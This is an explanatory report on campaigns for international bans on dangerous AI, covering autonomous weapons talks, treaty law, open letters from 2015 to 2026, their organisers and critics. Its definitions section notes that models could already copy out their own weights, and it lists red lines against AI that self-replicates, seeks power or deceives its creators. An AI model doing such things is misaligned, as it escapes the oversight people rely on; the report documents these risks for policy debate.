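# Campaigns for international bans on dangerous AI capabilities, and how they have fared against national competition

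## What is to be banned, and what makes a ban binding

Campaigns for international bans on dangerous AI seek a legal agreement among states that nobody will build or use certain kinds of artificial intelligence. Researchers, advocacy groups, former heads of government and some serving governments have pressed for such bans since at least 2015. The early campaigns dealt with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Later campaigns dealt with general-purpose AI, especially superintelligence, which greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of early December 2026, no binding international ban on any AI capability exists. A limit is binding if it creates a legal duty for the states that join it. A government can support a limit, and even sign one, without taking on that duty.

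Many campaigners want "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would agree never to allow. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the United Nations in September 2025, divides its examples into uses (what people do with a system) and behaviours (what the system itself does). Weapons and levels of capability raise problems of their own, so it helps to treat them as a third and fourth kind of target.

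### A weapon, a use, a behaviour, a level of capability

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework for restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. As of December 2025, the working definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, was a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand.

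This definition is broad because it goes by function. Even an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in a sense, since it explodes when someone steps on it, as the analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde pointed out in Arab News' *'A moral red line'*. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, there is no accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous, and most experts treat autonomy as a spectrum. The draft would have prohibited only systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and set conditions on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to go further and ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*.

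Such a ban is harder to verify than to define. According to Anews, public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a given attack. A remotely piloted drone may need only new software to pick its own targets, and an inspector examining the airframe would see no difference.

Control of nuclear launch is a use of AI, and a ban on it is easy to define because a human must always make the decision. The leaders of the United States and China agreed on this in 2024. Compliance is hard to confirm, because nuclear powers do not open their command systems to rivals. There is also a grey area where an officer has a minute or two to approve a machine's recommendation and in practice always does. Mass surveillance, another use on the campaigners' list, is harder to define. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021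 that opposes using AI for it. But there is no clear point at which a network of cameras becomes "mass" surveillance, and governments would put the threshold in very different places.

Among behaviours, campaigners most often name self-replication and automated self-improvement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines autonomous replication as the ability of AI systems to copy themselves, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. Someone could detect a copy running on a machine where nobody authorised it, and developers can test for the ability in a closed environment. But the ability has several parts, and a regulator would have to decide which of them should trigger a ban. By 2025 models could already set up cloud servers, write self-propagating code and, where security was simple, copy out their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).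 The same paper still judged them well short of the full ability.

Self-improvement has no comparable event. Engineers already use AI to build AI, and one objection raised in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) was that even a compiler optimisation, an automatic speed-up of a program, might count as self-improvement. One interviewee said that people can measure a concrete red line, but that the more concrete it gets, the less it has to do with the runaway process that worried them. Chinese and Western scientists who meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety have proposed shifting the burden of proof to developers. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to demonstrate, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the line, though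 someone would still have to define it first.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. (These campaigners do not want to ban all AI, which the US administration has called "Super Intelligence" since September 2026.) No inspector could apply this definition in time, because a test could show that a system had reached that level of capability only after somebody had built it.

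Proposals for agreements therefore limit something earlier in the process. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers restrictions on the size of new training runs, which can range from a mild slowdown to a full stop. The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds restrictions on research that contributes to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Inspectors can count chips and estimate computation, so these limits are far easier to check than superintelligence itself. But they are only proxies for dangerous capability, so a cap on compute would catch some harmless models and could miss a dangerous one trained efficiently. What counts as frontier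 also changes as the technology advances, so a treaty would have to fix the limit at a stated point.

### The forms a limit can take

A declaration is a joint statement of aims. States often choose that word because they do not want to create legal obligations, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. But a declaration is binding if the parties intended it to be, and their intention can be difficult to establish afterwards. The Joint Declaration that Britain and China made on Hong Kong in 1984, for example, is a treaty because both governments meant it to bind them.

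Voluntary commitments usually come from companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers pledged to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. Several have since published frameworks with such thresholds. In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified suitable safeguards. But each company writes its own thresholds and can change them.

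A moratorium is a halt that ends after a set time or once stated conditions are met, and it can be voluntary or binding. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls its proposal a "prohibition", but it is a moratorium. It would last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions are met, so a treaty that adopted its wording would need a body to do so.

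Campaigners need a treaty if a ban is to bind several countries towards one another. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Domestic law can also bind, and the European Union's AI Act already bans certain uses of AI, but only within the EU.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

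States usually begin by agreeing on a mandate, which sets the purpose of the talks. From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's expert group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, reminded delegates at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group could not have produced a treaty under those terms. In November 2026 the states agreed on a new mandate, whose wording left open whether the work would end in binding rules. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and everyone settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

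Next the negotiators adopt a text. By default, every state that helped draw it up must agree. At an international conference, a two-thirds vote is enough unless the conference chooses a different rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to the treaty's substance.

Governments then sign the treaty. Some treaties bind on signature, but a major multilateral one normally also requires ratification, the step by which a state formally consents to be bound. Until then, a signatory's only duty is not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A state can also attach a reservation, which exempts it from a particular provision, unless the treaty forbids this or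 the exemption would undercut the treaty's purpose.

Even then, the treaty may have no effect, because it enters into force only when states have met the conditions in its text, typically a minimum number of ratifications. Its parties must then carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it.

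The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how far apart these steps can be. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and commentators describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council member states, according to LexBlog. The EU is not a member state, so all three of those were still missing.

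The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", a phrase that Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The convention has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, because governments gain some reputation by signing and do not yet have to change their laws. Ratification would not turn it into a ban. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions to limit its effect, including one for most private-sector activity. Since private companies build most frontier AI, that exemption excludes much of what the superintelligence campaigns care about.

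The CCW's consensus rule is a further obstacle, because any one of its 128 states can block a decision by objecting. The members still managed to ban blinding lasers under this rule in 1995, but reluctant governments can demand weaker wording in exchange for not objecting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of doing this to the expert group's final report in September, which lost its references to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and is not neutral, but Austria's delegate also complained at the preparatory meeting about important deletions and last-minute changes by a few delegations.

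States can avoid a rule that lets one country block a decision by taking the issue to another forum. In October 2026, 163 countries voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with five against and nine abstaining. No single state could block that vote, but such a resolution does not create treaty obligations. Supporters of a ban can also write their own treaty, as governments frustrated with the slow talks on landmines did in the 1990s with the Ottawa Convention. The United States never ratified it, though over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

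### Verification, enforcement and the two leading states

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. Enforcement is what states do to a country or company they find violating it. A treaty can be legally binding and still provide for very little of either. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, for example, left each state to investigate its own incidents.

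Proposals on frontier AI go further. The organisers of the *Global Call* want a treaty, national regulators with power to license advanced systems and punish violations, and an independent technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes verification to guard against governments that join such an arrangement and then run a secret project. It proposes to deal with countries that stay outside through export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions.

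Pressure of that kind works poorly on a great power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent. START had detailed technical rules and elaborate compliance checks. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor agreement, alleging that the United States was not complying, and neither country had a higher authority to appeal to.

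Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models. A landmine treaty does some good even if the largest armies don't join, because the countries that do join lay fewer mines, but a ban on superintelligence fails if one country able to build it continues. The success of a ban on frontier AI therefore depends on the US and Chinese governments, however many others sign.

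Several kinds of evidence bear on whether rival governments might agree to limits. Public statements show who asked for what, but signing one is easy. Interviews and surveys give a better idea of how many people hold these views and how firmly, though the results depend on how the questions are worded. The record of diplomacy and legislation shows what governments did when they had to vote or commit themselves, and is usually the best guide to their intentions. Theory can identify the conditions under which rivals would accept limits, but not whether those conditions hold. The history of arms control includes real cases of rivals accepting limits, though on technologies that differ from AI in important ways. Technical studies can establish whether inspectors could detect cheating, which matters only if governments are willing to let them in.

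## Public statements from 2015 to 2026 and the groups behind them

Open letters make up most of the public record of these campaigns. Their demands changed over time, and the range of signatories grew.

### Letters against autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, helped organise the letter. It called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The proposed ban did not cover cruise missiles, or drones whose human operators make all the targeting decisions.

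The signatories worried mainly that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons don't need expensive materials that are hard to get, so they expected every significant military power to mass-produce them once one had started, and terrorists and dictators to buy them on the black market. The signatories also pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

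*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed the letter at its launch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, later counted 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 (about one in seven) were researchers. FLI's page for the letter now shows 34,378 signatories. They include Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

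A second letter came from company founders in August 2017. It was addressed to the CCW, whose new group of experts had been due to meet for the first time that week, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 founders from 26 countries, though the Future of Life Institute's page for *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) lists 110 signatures, including those of Chinese and Russian robotics entrepreneurs. The founders begged governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but did not mention a ban. Only the accompanying press release did, as Fortune (2017) noticed.

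The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), is the only one of these texts that a signatory could break, because it covers the signatories' own conduct. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, and they called on governments to pass laws against them. The pledge has no inspector and no penalty for breaking it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Press Release for LAWS Pledge* (2018), over 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals had signed by its launch in July 2018. The individual and institutional signatures now total 5,218.

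In July 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a ban. FLI's page for the pledge now lists 30, including China but not the United States or Russia.

### 2023: a pause, then a warning

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) turned to general-purpose AI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, developers would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

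Totals for this letter differ widely, mostly because people counted at different times. Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories on 29 March, while the Future of Life Institute's own page shows 31,810. The early lists were also unreliable. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that the text had leaked before its release date and that pranksters had added people who had never signed. It then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, but said that not every signatory agreed with all of the letter.

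The laboratories did not pause. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had made headlines and started a debate but had not affected the industry's pace.

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the March letter. According to TIME, all three signed the next one, a single 22-word sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) shows that the signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for any specific action. On its page for the statement, the Center said it wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to show how many experts shared them. The statement attracted people who would never have signed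 a demand to stop work on AI, including people doing that work.

### Chinese and Western scientists

Most of the early letters came from American and British institutions, which left open the question of China's involvement. Four computer scientists tried to address it by founding the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Two of them, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other two are Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

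The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the red lines on self-replication and self-improvement, along with others on AI that seeks power or deceives its creators. Participants then presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the participants' own account, and it mentions no commitment. In Venice later that year, the scientists suggested that states could enforce global standards by making access to their markets conditional on compliance, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

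In the London declaration of 2026, signatories warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities that only states have now. They called on governments to recognise this as a common threat and coordinate against it, and said that biological misuse would soon follow, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Rival states may find it easier to agree to keep weapons away from third parties than to limit themselves.

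The IDAIS statements have few signatories, but they are the best evidence in this record that people outside the West also worry about losing control of AI. They cannot show whether Yao and Zhang speak for anyone in the Chinese government.

### 2025: red lines and a prohibition

Two appeals came out within five weeks of each other in the autumn of 2025. One, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, was launched in September and aimed at diplomats. It called on governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations signed it. The individual signatories included former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Peru, and several people inside AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The organisations included the Chinese developer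 Z.ai and two Beijing research institutes.

The organisers say they do not endorse any specific red line and that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. This helped them collect so many signatures, but a signature does not show which prohibitions the person would accept. In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. Six subjects came up at every workshop, including autonomous weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control.

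The end-of-2026 deadline was looser than it looked. In their published FAQ, the organisers suggested that by then states might pass a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a ministerial statement launching them. Either step would fall far short of putting enforceable rules in place. With under four weeks of the year left, governments had not agreed on any such rules.

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported the launch that day, which confirms the date. Two other sources give different dates. FLI's list of its letters gives 22 September 2025, and Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, begins with the word "Today" under the date 27 March 2026.

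This statement started with about 800 signatures and grew quickly. The blogger Zvi reported 32,214 soon afterwards in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000. One version of the statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest figure, 134,015, appears on the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s list of its letters, beside an entry from late March 2026, and is probably the most recent. FLI confirms email addresses, filters duplicates and has staff review the names, but nearly all the signatories are members of the public with no special knowledge of AI.

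Between 2023 and 2025, the demand became stronger but harder to measure. The 2023 pause letter, addressed first to companies, set a minimum length for the pause and used an existing model, GPT-4, as its threshold. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which nobody had yet built, and set conditions for lifting it rather than an end date. It was also easier to sign, because it did not require anybody to give up a product they already used.

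### Who signed after the scientists

Religious leaders, human rights groups and technology companies had already called for a ban on autonomous weapons by 2018, according to Human Rights Watch. Campaigns on general-purpose AI gained a much wider range of supporters with the October 2025 statement. Its signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the same text as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. FLI sought this mix deliberately because it wanted to reach Trump's supporters while his White House staff were working to reduce limits on AI, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development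 of AI 'superintelligence'*.

Unions and parents' groups joined these campaigns with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026). Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The full list has hundreds of organisations but is uneven. It includes a river club and a society of audiobook narrators, and some entries appear twice.

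The declaration repeats the 2025 prohibition almost word for word, but as one of 33 principles. Others cover addictive chatbots, children, personal data and criminal penalties for executives. It does not call for a treaty. The coalition grew partly because the agenda broadened, and a teachers' union that endorsed the whole list may care much more about children than about superintelligence.

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including nuclear weapons experts, clergy and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met near Rome for an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. They adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), known as the Rome Declaration. It calls for a treaty prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, which is the most conventional demand in any of these statements. The participants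 also wanted a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, and they opposed fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, unless people could monitor and halt it. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point and said its practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

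Less than two weeks later, employees of the companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Fortune (2026). The number of signatories soon reached 1,324, as Willison noted. By the first evening, 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%) had signed, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Zvi, 2026). Staff of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, were absent. The percentages are based on LinkedIn's staff numbers and include employees who do no research.

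These signatories asked for tools to slow AI development but did not call for their use. Some had doubts about even this limited request. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take.

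The Center for AI Safety then took the call for a slowdown to a mass audience through Team Human's autumn 2026 petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". YouTube creators lead it, including Mark Rober, whose channel has 83 million subscribers. The figure of more than 300 million advertised on the site is the creators' combined subscriber count, not the number of people who signed.

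| Date | Organiser | Demand | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Russell and Walsh, with FLI | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | 34,378; about one in seven were researchers in an earlier count | None that the organisers or press remarked on |
| August 2017 | Walsh, with FLI | That CCW states "find a way to protect us all"; a ban only in the press release | 116 founders of AI and robotics companies | Large arms manufacturers |
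| July 2018 | FLI | National and international laws; signatories promise not to help build or use the weapons | 5,218 individuals and organisations | US and Russia not among the 30 states that FLI's page now lists as backing a ban |
| March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 researchers, executives and members of the public | Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
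| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | No specific measure; extinction risk as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists, other academics and company heads | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist |
| March 2024 (IDAIS Beijing) | IDAIS | No AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power or deceives its creators | A small group of senior Chinese and Western scientists | Heads of the leading US developers |
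| September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | An enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Heads of the leading US developers |
| October 2025 | FLI | No superintelligence before broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | 134,015, mostly members of the public | Heads of the leading US developers |
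| March 2026 | FLI and a coalition | The same prohibition, with 32 other principles | Hundreds of organisations, including unions and churches; no published total | Every leading AI developer |
| July 2026 (Rome) | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | A treaty against reckless integration of AI into nuclear command, control and launch | Over 200 participants | Governments of nuclear-armed states |
| July 2026 (*Pacing the Frontier*) | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI | US support for international work on tools to pace automated AI research | 1,324 employees of AI companies | Staff of SpaceX (xAI) |
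| Autumn 2026 | Center for AI Safety | A global slowdown through international agreements | YouTube creators and their audiences; no published total | None that the organisers or press remarked on |

### The organisers and their money

FLI is behind more of these texts than any other group. It was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The physicist Max Tegmark chairs it and Anthony Aguirre runs it. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, donated tokens then worth several hundred million dollars, which made FLI far richer than most of its allies. In February 2026 FLI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

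The Future of Life Institute also funds other groups, so the movement is more closely connected than it appears from the list of organisers. It funded the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose interim director, Mark Nitzberg, helped organise the *Global Call*. Nitzberg is also executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley.

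The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, were the lead organisers of the *Global Call*. Both put most of their effort into workshops with diplomats and experts, and less into mass petitions.

The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, does research as well as campaigning. The *Global Call*'s website also lists Hendrycks as an adviser to two AI companies, xAI and Scale AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has studied how to control superintelligent machines since the early 2000s, long before most AI researchers took the subject seriously. Its staff wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is much more detailed than any open letter. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's centre have all received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation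 funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving.

PauseAI relies on volunteers and street protests. It endorsed both the *Global Call* and the Pro-Human declaration. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded, mainly lobbies lawmakers. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that welcomed the 2015 letter, began in 2013 and has campaigned only on autonomous weapons.

The groups disagree about what to ask for. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing", Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that developing superintelligence more slowly would lead to the same outcome. Miotti wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with other AI development continuing. The *Team Human* campaign also supports the 2025 prohibition, but it would slow frontier AI in general by tracking chips and setting up an international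 watchdog. A general slowdown would restrain companies immediately, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone might not restrain them until someone was close to building it.

The statements share many signatories. Russell announced the 2015 letter, signed the 2017 one, co-founded IDAIS, and signed both 2025 appeals and the Pro-Human declaration. Bengio was involved in almost as many. Adding up the signature totals would count such people several times, and the dozen statements represent fewer than a dozen independent judgments.

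### Criticisms and replies

Critics often complain that the texts do not define their terms, and this is true of the 2025 statement. In its preamble, superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas in the press release it need only outperform them on "most" such tasks. A system that beat every human at two thirds of cognitive tasks would meet only the second definition. FLI also did not say how broad the scientific consensus or how strong the public support must be. The Rome Declaration's treaty would forbid "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear systems, but every nuclear power will say that its own integration is not reckless. Clarke calls the request in *Pacing the Frontier* vague.

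One reply is that a short statement serves a different purpose from a treaty. Zvi reads the 2025 text as saying that, under present conditions, nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. He thinks it is worth establishing publicly that many people believe this, even without a concrete policy attached. This is a fair defence of the statement as a starting point, but on this reading the 134,015 signatures do not show support for any particular law.

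Russell answered differently, saying that the 2025 text is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a request for adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it might cause human extinction. Similarly, a regulator who refuses to approve a drug until trials show that it is safe has not banned medicine. Russell's description fits the first condition well but not the second, under which the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists had judged safe. As long as no developer can meet the first condition, the effect is a ban, and most of the campaign's supporters call it one.

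Critics have also long complained that warnings of doom advertise the product. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. LeCun made a related charge against Amodei, whom he called "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building it. LeCun also thought that large language models were overrated and heading for a dead end, a view that has held up poorly. By October 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code, according to a stock-market filing that FLI cites. The hype charge also fits some signatories much better than others. Russell, for example, has warned of an AI bubble that could burst as the dot-com boom did, a warning unlikely to help sell AI.

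Campaigners have also exaggerated public support. In a poll that FLI released with the 2025 statement, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached that figure by counting everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race.

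Researchers who study the harms of existing AI raised a separate objection to the pause letter in 2023. The first work cited in the letter's notes is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied publicly that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing bias. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, but its remedy applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, not to those already on sale. The Pro-Human declaration addresses this criticism, because most of its principles concern products that people use now.

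The hardest criticism to dismiss is that some signatories developed AI at their own companies after signing. Three company heads declared in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then went on building more capable models. Musk signed the pause letter and launched xAI within months. Some critics suspected that established companies wanted regulations smaller rivals could not afford, but that cannot explain why many philosophers, economists and physicists with no company to protect signed the extinction statement.

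The executives defend continuing by saying that stopping alone would only give somebody else the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among American developers that a slowdown may become necessary, and that no laboratory can begin one alone without falling behind. The argument is coherent, and a company that held this view would press hard for binding rules on every developer, including itself.

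In November 2026 a group of public figures, including Tegmark and Aguirre, signed a statement to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its bid for technological dominance. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) sets out the case against the company. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all", while Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In February it had dropped a promise to pause unsafe development. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement and push for legislation that would make its competitors stop too. The signatories whom the institute singles out include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging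 Face.

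## Interviews and surveys of signatories, researchers and the public

Interviews can help establish which parts of a statement its signatories agreed with and whether they expected anyone to act on it, which their signatures alone don't show. Surveys reach the much larger number of people who never signed anything.

### Why people signed the pause letter

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) is based on a course project in which two MIT students contacted early signatories of the 2023 pause letter within weeks of its release. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories, and others answered in writing. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors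 and chief executives.

Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe that anyone who signed had expected one. Some disagreed with the letter itself. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. A large majority did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter.

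A minority took the demand literally. The software researcher James Koppel thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

Most of the signatories wanted to get somebody's attention. Reiner hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Perilli doubted that this would work on people who believed they could be the first to build human-level AI. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators because he thought that they, unlike a thousand signatures, could make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, would have been happy if the moratorium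 failed but the public started paying attention to the risks. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, signed because the text, on average, matched what he believed.

Everyone who replied thought AI development was moving too fast, and nobody wanted to leave it entirely to the free market. They disagreed about the remedy. Vardi, Phillip Isola of MIT and an anonymous respondent raised the idea, with varying certainty, of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, wanted strong rules for industry but none that would hold back research. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. They also had different worries, from misinformation and lost jobs to the power of a few large companies. Isola worried most about weapons, and expected an arms race because the country with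 the most powerful AI would have an advantage.

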